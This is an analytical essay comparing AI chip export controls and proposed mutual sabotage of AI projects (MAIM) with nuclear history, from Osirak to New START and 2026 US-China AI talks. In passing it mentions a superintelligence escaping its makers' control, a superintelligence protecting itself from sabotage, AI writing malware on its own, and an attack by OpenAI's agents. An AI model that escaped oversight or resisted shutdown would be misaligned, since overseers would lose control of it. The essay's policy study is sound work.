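Huawei makes the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, the Ascend series. It cannot legally use TSMC, so it relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which has to work with older printing machines. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips and can outperform an Nvidia system of 72. It uses about four times as much electricity, but China has surplus power.

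In November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was "a paucity of orders". In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind". He was defending American policy, so he had reason to play down Chinese progress. Chinese developers probably still wanted Nvidia's chips, since some were renting them abroad. The lack of orders therefore seems to reflect Beijing's wish to be independent more than confidence that Huawei has caught up.

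China is also starting to restrict its own technology. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export control list. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft would exempt anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. The draft would therefore not stop Moonshot's foreign customers from using K3, but it would give Beijing a way to keep a better model at home later. Officials had already discussed this with Alibaba, ByteDance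 and Z.ai by July.

China's commerce ministry said that its proposed export controls on AI and other technologies were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI that writes malicious software by itself. The ministry also said that the controls are not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Export controls can drive customers away. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Expanding Tools Control Foreign-Related Economic Activity*, a third of the European companies affected by China's existing controls were looking for suppliers elsewhere.

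### Whether the chip controls work

In an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire argues that the controls are working and that China is becoming more dependent on American technology. His example is K3, which is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced chips in data centres, almost all of them from American companies. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage of chips. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to Nvidia chips overseas.

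Opponents of the controls argue that they give China a reason to develop substitutes for what it can't buy. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the West's dominance in chips is temporary and that export controls can only buy time. The controls also cost American companies sales that would pay for research. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* predicts that they will "cripple" American makers of chip tools. It cites a 2024 New York Federal Reserve study that found significant costs for the companies whose technology the controls were supposed to protect.

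Both arguments are partly right. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have pursued self-reliance anyway. The controls gave Huawei customers who could not reliably buy from Nvidia, which subsidies could not easily have done. But the restrictions on tools limit how many chips SMIC can make for those customers. The H200 decision tested the idea that selling China good chips would keep it dependent on American ones. China ordered very few, which counts against the idea.

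Nobody has a good estimate of how far the controls have set China back. Chinese models are still only months behind American ones, so the controls have not opened a gap of years. Without them, China might have been level or ahead. Chinese companies have also used stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, so the gap is weak evidence of what a well-enforced ban would do. The November rule might provide a better test, but its effects won't show up in new models for some time.

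### Uranium and chips compared

Both materials are scarce because few factories can make them. But a bomb needs only tens of kilograms of enriched uranium, so one working plant is enough to make a country a nuclear power. To compete in AI, a country needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips and has to keep buying or making more. China could therefore learn to make excellent chips and still not have enough of them for years. This makes the controls more useful than they would be if a few chips were enough.

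Small amounts of either material are easy to hide. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium, which the IAEA classes as a "significant quantity", is about the size of a grapefruit, and a smuggled AI server looks much like any other. Large sites are easier to find. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, for example, uses around 150 megawatts, as much as a city. But while an inspector can infer the likely purpose of uranium from its enrichment, they cannot tell from outside a data centre whether its chips are training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Chips that transmit data about their use might make this possible to check, if governments agreed to such monitoring.

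Civilian use makes chips harder to control than uranium. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, far below weapons grade, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer countries nuclear electricity while forbidding them the bomb. Chips have no such dividing line, because a hospital and an army can use the same H200. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development, unlike that of nuclear weapons, is spread across tens of companies and countries. A chip ban therefore deprives many peaceful users of something valuable, which gives them a reason to evade the ban or pay for a substitute.

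Uranium also stays useful much longer than chips do. Uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its radioactivity, so a country that has made enough for a bomb can keep it indefinitely. Chips wear out within years and go out of date even sooner. The H200 was Nvidia's best chip when customers began receiving it in 2024, but by November 2026 it was in the second tier. This helps the country imposing the controls, because a rival cannot rely on a stockpile for long and smugglers have to keep bringing in new chips.

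The falling cost of AI makes it harder to hold back a rival by withholding chips. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Better designs need less, but there is a physical minimum, and a first bomb today would still take kilograms. By contrast, Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $6,000 in two years. This is the cost of using a model, and it falls partly because chips get cheaper, so it doesn't directly measure the computing needed to train one. But training needs have fallen too. DeepSeek-V3.2 roughly matched Grok 4 with far less computation.

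Chip controls are therefore better at keeping a rival behind than at preventing it from gaining any particular ability. The leader also benefits from cheaper computing, and can use its larger supply of chips to move further ahead. But if a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a country with a few thousand older chips will probably be able to train a similar model within a few years.

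## Threats, sabotage and preventive attack

Export controls may fail to keep a rival behind. A government that expects a rival to overtake it, or is already far behind, may consider destroying what the rival is building. Strategists call this a preventive attack, which means using force now because the enemy is likely to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, strikes first at an enemy who is about to attack.

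### American debates about preventive war

In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the United States were realistic, it would not let any country that was not a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy the factories of any that tried. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a campaigner against the bomb, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control. In August 1950, two months into the Korean War, Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said that Americans should be willing to become "aggressors for peace". President Truman disowned the speech and told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". The air force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic bases in a week.

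Officials also had practical objections to a preventive attack. NSC-68, a secret strategy paper of April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Western Europe. The United States had only a handful of bombs at first, and by the time it had hundreds, the Soviet Union had some too.

In September 1953, a month after the Soviet "layer cake" test, President Eisenhower wrote to his Secretary of State that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force Americans to ask whether they had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The next spring, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious threat. Eisenhower rejected the idea. In June 1954 he asked a group of officers what they would do after winning, with a ruined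 country stretching from the Elbe to Vladivostok and no government to run it. Around the end of that year, his administration formally ruled out preventive war.

### The plan to strike China

President Kennedy was more tempted to attack China's nuclear programme. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs gave him options ranging from sabotage and blockade to bombing. In July he told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or let the United States do so, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

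Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, studied the options in 1964 and advised against an attack. He thought a few Chinese bombs would change little, because China could not use them first without inviting its own destruction. A strike would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and the United States could not be sure it had found all the important sites. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked, but that if the two countries were already fighting for some other reason, the United States would look closely at bombing the nuclear sites.

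China tested its bomb a month later, and the test showed that Robert Johnson had been right to doubt American analysts' list of targets. They had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, which they did not think China could yet produce in quantity.

### Osirak

Iraq was building a French reactor called Osirak near Baghdad, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed Saddam Hussein wanted it to produce plutonium. In April 1979 saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli, blew up parts of the reactor in a French warehouse, but France repaired the damage. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed the reactor itself.

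Begin's defenders point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it invaded Kuwait and fought the United States. The raid closed off the plutonium route, and France never rebuilt the Osirak reactor. But the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the raid, Saddam started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium, which employed thousands of people, compared with hundreds in the earlier effort. The 1991 war probably interrupted this programme a few years before it would have produced a bomb.

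Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor seems to have delayed Iraq's nuclear programme in the short run but made Iraq more determined in the long run. The 1991 Gulf War, which Israel had not planned, then ended the programme. Syria, by contrast, apparently never tried to replace the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. Whether an attack works therefore depends on how badly the target country wants the weapon and whether it can afford to start again. China and the United States could both afford to rebuild a data centre.

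Israel or the United States has bombed nuclear sites in three countries, Iraq, Syria and, in 2025, Iran, none of which had a nuclear weapon. In 1969, after China had tested a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react, but the Soviet Union did not carry out the attack.

### What mutual assured destruction needs

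By the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other whichever struck first, a condition called mutual assured destruction, or MAD. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, eventually defined the American requirement as the ability to kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after absorbing a surprise attack.

The size of an arsenal matters less for preventing a first strike than how much of it would survive one. A thousand bombers parked in the open would tempt an enemy to strike first and their owner to use them before losing them, while a few submarines that nobody can find would create neither temptation. To be deterred, the enemy also has to know that the surviving weapons exist and would reach their targets. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore hid where their submarines were but made sure the other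 side knew about them.

James Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares two nuclear powers to bidders at an auction, each offering to run a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side may win if it cares more about what is at stake, because it can still raise that risk after losing on the battlefield.

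### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) proposed an AI counterpart to mutual assured destruction, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Their strategy also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and staying competitive with China.

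Their reasoning starts from the fear that superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. China would rather risk a war than accept American domination, so it would sabotage an American project that seemed close to success, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. Each would also have reason to sabotage the other's project because it would endanger both countries if it escaped its makers' control. Expecting sabotage, each government would hold back from building superintelligence alone.

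The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on the project, then covertly degrade the training of its models. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally fire missiles at them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the threat would be most stable if governments told each other about these steps in advance, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of them to tell a dangerous project from a harmless one.

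They presented much of this as a description of the existing situation, arguing that large AI projects were already easy to sabotage and that states already had the means. Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the proposal does not clearly separate what states will do from what they should do. A defender of the proposal distinguishes the two in a reply under their article, saying that states can already spy on and cripple projects that need huge data centres, and that they should work to keep it that way.

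Events since March 2025 give limited support to the first claim. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, the US government's known responses were accusations and tighter rules on chips. China has answered American advances with subsidies and its own models. Secret sabotage may have occurred, and a lead of a few months may be too small to provoke it. But there is no public sign that either country is holding back for fear of sabotage.

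MAIM also resembles MAD less than its name suggests. Under MAD, a country can own as many nuclear weapons as it likes and faces retaliation only if it uses them, whereas under MAIM, its rival attacks while it is still building the AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on neither side being able to strike first successfully. MAIM is more like the raid on Osirak, except that the target would be a nuclear power.

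### Seeing the danger and agreeing on a threshold

Progress towards superintelligence is harder to recognise than a nuclear launch, because it is gradual and much of it happens in software. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing" problem, because a country could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

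The defender answers by proposing a threshold of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human researchers. Such an "intelligence recursion" would probably take months, long enough for spies to notice it and saboteurs to disrupt it. Governments could refine the threshold through talks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly says China would probably have time to respond if the transition took months or years, but might miss a sudden jump caused by a new algorithm.

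Full automation of AI research is a better threshold than "superintelligence", but companies are approaching it gradually, as AI takes over more of the work of building its successors. A spy outside the company could hardly tell whether AI was doing 80 percent of that work or all of it. If China attacked at 80 percent, most of the world would see an unprovoked attack on a business, but if it waited for certainty, it might act too late.

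Mazarr had criticised MAIM in 2025 with two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They feared that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", which could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". American analysts have misjudged a rival's progress before, as with the first Soviet bomb and the missile gap, but nobody had committed to bombing a factory based on those estimates.

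### Whether sabotage would work

A country can rebuild a data centre, move the work elsewhere or build the next one underground. Developers may learn to train a model across many smaller sites. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Covert methods would avoid some of these problems, but Wildeford and Delaney note that nobody knows how well they would work.

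Iran's nuclear programme is a discouraging precedent for sabotage. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium, and fifteen years later both countries bombed its nuclear sites. Stuxnet did delay the programme somewhat, and a delay might matter more in AI, where a lead lasts only months.

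MAIM's defender concedes that new methods could make projects harder to attack, and suggests that governments which value stability could agree to keep their computing centralised and vulnerable. A country that agreed would have to leave its most valuable industry open to attack by its main rival, and trust that rival to attack only for the agreed reason. Criminals and other states could use the same openings.

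Companies have strong reasons to want better security, which would help them stop thieves and competitors. *Against racing to AGI* points out that better protection against cyberattack would make MAIM more dangerous, because the threat would then depend on missiles alone.

David Abecassis, a researcher at MIRI, took a more sympathetic approach in April 2025 and considered how to change MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence. Stealing a model's weights may avoid the problem of destruction, and the defender counts it as a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap between the two countries without destroying anything. This is probably the most realistic version, but it would leave both countries with the dangerous system, so it doesn't address loss of control.

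### Escalation between nuclear powers

A Chinese threat to attack an American data centre is credible only if China would risk American retaliation. The Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney think Chinese leaders might do nothing because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

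Mueller, in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is less sure that nuclear weapons would protect a data centre. They probably deter a large missile attack, but nobody would believe a threat to use them against an attack below some threshold, and neither side knows exactly where that threshold is. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which is difficult after covert sabotage. And a country losing the race may not mind if its own data centres are destroyed in return, since it has less to lose. Small, deniable attacks are therefore the hardest to deter, though they are also the least likely to stop a determined superpower.

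Rehman and his colleagues called the threat to sabotage a rival "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the aggressor is the country seeking total dominance through superintelligence, and that sabotage is self-defence that keeps the balance of power. The reply has some force if the country is seeking dominance, but that may be hard to tell from outside, because a project to dominate the world and a project to sell better software could use the same chips, models and staff.

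### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

MAIM assumes that superintelligence would bring domination, which Fearon doubts. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. Suppose a country has 100 hidden warheads and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If those chances are independent, the chance of destroying them all is

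0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so there is a 63 percent chance that at least one survives. Even at 99.9 percent for each warhead, the chance that one survives is almost 10 percent.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. Fearon suggests using decoys and choosing routes and targets at random, since no amount of intelligence can predict a random choice without more information. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of enemy ships. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences.

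An attack on the systems that carry orders to the weapons would be more worrying, because it could disable all the weapons at once, and the calculation above would no longer apply. Fearon proposes cutting those systems off from outside networks more thoroughly. He adds that such damage would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the orders got through.

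The philosophical objection is that people cannot foresee what a superintelligence would do. Rendall and colleagues compare people who attempt this with gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives governments no basis for planning. It also undermines MAIM as much as it undermines Fearon's argument, because an unpredictable superintelligence might protect itself from sabotage too. For systems that people can describe, Fearon has the better argument, and it removes the strongest reason to attack.

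### When a preventive attack becomes likely

However, leaders act on their own beliefs, which may differ from Fearon's. In 2025 RAND ran exercises in which players advised the US government after the imagined arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI gave an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The exercises only show what people say when no lives are at stake, but the link between this belief and haste is plausible.

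Mueller argues that two things must happen before an AI race leads to war. National leaders must first come to want an attack, for example because they fear for their country's survival, and then decide that it would work well enough to be worthwhile. He cites a 2025 working paper by two other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, on the less obvious danger that the country ahead in the race may also attack, to keep its advantage.

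A rough calculation shows how demanding the second condition is. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 percent chance that an American project will bring domination, and think an attack would cut this to 10 percent. If they regard nuclear war as being as bad as domination, they should attack only if they think the chance of the attack causing nuclear war is less than the 10 percentage points of risk it would remove. They would have to be fairly sure how close the project is to succeeding, how much damage they could do and how the Americans would react, all of which are very hard to know.

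Rendall and colleagues also see reasons for doubt. They say politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and, like Burdette and Demelash, they find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless activity. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think the most dangerous moment would be a visible intelligence explosion.

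Mueller thinks China may prefer to let American companies spend the money and make the mistakes, steal or copy what works, and then try to use it better. A country following this plan would not want to destroy the projects it was learning from. Chinese companies' success as followers makes this more likely than an attack for now. Copying would appeal less to Beijing if it thought the United States could make its lead permanent.

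### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and the United States has long sold the island weapons without promising to defend it. TSMC makes most of the world's best AI chips there. It has also started making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its factories are still in Taiwan.

American export controls have made American and Chinese interests in Taiwan's chip factories less alike. American companies depend on the factories, while China can't legally buy their best AI chips. A war that wrecked them would therefore hurt the American AI industry more than the Chinese one, so Beijing has one less reason to keep the peace. China would gain little by capturing the factories intact, because they need foreign machines, parts and engineers to keep running.

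Destroying TSMC would nevertheless be a poor way to stop an American project that was close to success. The chips already in American data centres would keep working, and the shortage would take months to matter. An attack would make more sense as a way to slow the United States over several years, but a Chinese government with that much time would also have alternatives to war, such as building up its own chip industry.

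A war over Taiwan is more likely to start for long-standing reasons, with AI adding to the danger. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would raise tension and so increase the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait turned into a war. Fearon thinks AI that improved the targeting of conventional missiles could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack. In general, though, he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to move across open ground or water, where sensors can find them. Mueller notes that once a war had begun, either side might bomb the other's data centres to weaken it. American officials left open a similar option in September 1964, when they ruled out a surprise attack on China's nuclear sites but not an attack during a war.

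### Resilience instead of threats

Some of MAIM's critics want to make attacks pointless. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also spy more closely on Chinese progress, keep up in AI, and make its data centres, power grid and hospitals harder to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so there would be no single moment when a rival had to choose between attack and defeat. He thinks the more likely dangers along the way are terrorists with new weapons and AI systems that cause harm on their own, and that bombing the other superpower would not help with either.

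Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also put resilience first in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They take inspiration from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry, and want the United States to be able to survive whatever happens on the way to AGI, whether or not it wins the race.

Resilience doesn't require the rival's consent and would also help against criminals and accidents. But it is expensive, and Mueller warns that protecting some targets may achieve little if an attacker can choose unprotected ones instead. It can also look threatening. Mazarr proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which is close to what a country secretly trying to build superintelligence first would do. Chinese leaders could not easily tell the difference, and they would find it harder to keep a promise not to attack if they could no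 longer see the facilities it covered.

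## When rivals have agreed to limits

A government is more likely to keep a promise to limit a weapon if it can see that its rival is doing the same. American officials worked on this problem for the atomic bomb in early 1946 and concluded that countries should not have their own atomic industries, because inspectors could never police them.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

That January the UN General Assembly, in its first resolution, set up a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had to prepare the American position. Five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, helped him. Oppenheimer, the only physicist among them, supplied many of the ideas. The government published the result, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, in March.

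The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Reactors built for electricity also make plutonium. If every country ran its own reactors and enrichment plants, inspectors would have to prove that nobody was diverting a little of a legal output, and the engineers they were watching would know the plant much better than they did. The authority would also do its own weapons research, so that it knew at least as much as any country trying to cheat. Countries would keep only safer work, such as small research reactors, under licence. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant would not have to work out what it was for, because having one would break the rules.

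The Authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its own soil, but other governments would notice and would have plants of their own to fall back on.

Under the plan, the United States would give up its nuclear monopoly in stages. It would first release the scientific information other countries needed to discuss the plan. The Authority would then survey the world's uranium and take over the mines, and later the factories. The consultants left the timetable to negotiators and did not ask the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

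### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom the Senate trusted, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch presented it on 14 June 1946, after adding fixed punishments for any country that broke the rules and a requirement that the Security Council's permanent members give up their veto over those punishments. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

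Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, the veto would stay, and talks about international control could follow.

Moscow had clear reasons to refuse the American plan. The United States would have kept its monopoly for years while foreigners mapped Soviet uranium and visited Soviet industry, gathering information that would have been very useful for choosing bombing targets. An Authority in which America's friends had a majority would have owned Soviet mines. Stalin would also have had to stop the crash programme he had ordered ten months earlier. According to Hatz, a 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues concludes from this case that a plan which locks in one country's lead cannot look fair to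 its rival. But Gromyko's plan was no fairer. The Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb, and his plan asked the Americans to destroy theirs before anyone could check for a Soviet programme.

At the end of December the UN commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent to take effect, and the talks continued without result until 1949.

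### Whether any version could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe treat the years from 1944 to 1951 as a rare period in which powerful people seriously considered giving up a decisive weapon. According to Hatz's summary, they think support for the idea faded because of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring.

Better American diplomacy could have dealt with some of this. Baruch's attack on the veto gained him very little, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could only go to war or do nothing, whatever the voting rules. The negotiators might also have offered more if they had not shared Groves's belief that the American monopoly would last.

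The order of the steps was a much harder problem. As a compromise, the United States could have stopped production and sealed its bombs while the uranium survey began. Two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve this in the same year that Congress stopped sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Stalin would have had to let foreign inspectors travel around a country whose weakness he was trying to hide. It is hard to imagine a plan for international ownership that both the Senate and Stalin would have accepted.

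In a 2024 work that Hatz reviews, Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that new technologies may need controls as ambitious as those proposed in 1946, though they admit there is no modern precedent.

### The test ban of 1963

The first important nuclear limit came seventeen years later and was far more modest. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been discussing a ban on all nuclear tests since 1958. Air filters could detect an explosion in the atmosphere from thousands of kilometres away, but an underground test looked much like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 they were asking for seven visits a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

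The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager to reach an agreement. It also showed how badly they communicated. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype line, the "hotline". In July their negotiators met in Moscow, gave up on banning underground tests, and within two weeks finished a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

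The Cuban missile crisis was one of several reasons the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963. Parents were worried about fallout in milk, and both countries had just completed large series of tests, so they gave up less by stopping than they would have two years earlier. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race. The United States carried out more than half of all its nuclear tests after signing it, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere.

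### What SALT, ABM and START counted

Limits on the weapons themselves became possible only after the Soviet Union had caught up. In 1962 the United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By 1970 the Soviet Union had at least as many land-based intercontinental missiles as the United States, and both countries could count them by satellite. Missile silos were easy to spot because they are large and take many months to dig, and missile submarines were about as easy to spot in shipyards.

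In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, but the Americans had more bombers and better technology. Each side would use its own satellites to check the other, and both promised not to interfere with those satellites or hide weapons from them.

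Satellite images could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT I did not limit that number. The United States and the Soviet Union both put several warheads on each missile, and the American total of long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed on the same day, limited missile defences because a country that could shoot down most of the missiles that survived its own attack might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would respond by building more missiles. The treaty stopped that cycle for thirty years, until the United States withdrew in 2002.

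The Soviet Union accepted inspectors only at the end of the Cold War, under Mikhail Gorbachev. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 let inspectors visit missile bases and count the objects on a missile while a cover hid the warheads' design. The Americans also cut up old bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces outside for Soviet and later Russian satellites to photograph.

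| Agreement | What it capped | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| SALT I, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Bombers and the number of warheads per missile |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences, at first to two sites per country | Weapons of attack |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 long-range warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Stored warheads and short-range weapons |
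| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Stored warheads and short-range weapons |

These agreements mostly limited things that each side could count, and the rivals kept competing in other areas. The agreements account for only part of the fall in the world's nuclear arsenals, from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026. The American stockpile had started to shrink in 1967, five years before SALT. Many short-range weapons were eliminated after 1991 because the American and Soviet presidents each announced cuts without a treaty.

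### Nuclear limits in 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two countries never made this a formal agreement. They hold about 10,500 warheads between them, and no treaty now caps that number.

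China has never accepted a cap on its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated its stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and the low 600s in 2024, and expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) explains that China has always rejected three-way reductions with the United States and Russia on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

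On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no talks on limits. One small sign of movement was that Xi's statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. But Trump said that when he asked China to stop building, the Chinese asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons, and that this was "a hard thing" for him. American and Chinese officials last held a formal meeting on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

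### The American and Chinese talks on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They created no way to verify this, but the promise was easy to make because neither government had shown any wish to give a computer that power.

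Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed a channel for AI concerns (eNCA, *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage*, 2026). Trump meanwhile publicly opposed new rules, saying on the morning of the Washington summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

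After the summit, the two governments also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for warning each other about incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

A 1971 agreement is a closer precedent for the incident channel than the Cold War hotline, to which commentators compared it. In that agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Both sides knew what such an accident would look like, but what would count as an AI incident is much less clear, as Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. For example, nobody has said whether Washington would have had to report the attack by OpenAI's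 agents in July. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A government might also keep quiet because a warning would reveal a weakness or a hidden ability.

Bessent described the plans in more detail on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. On 16 November the US tightened its chip controls, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

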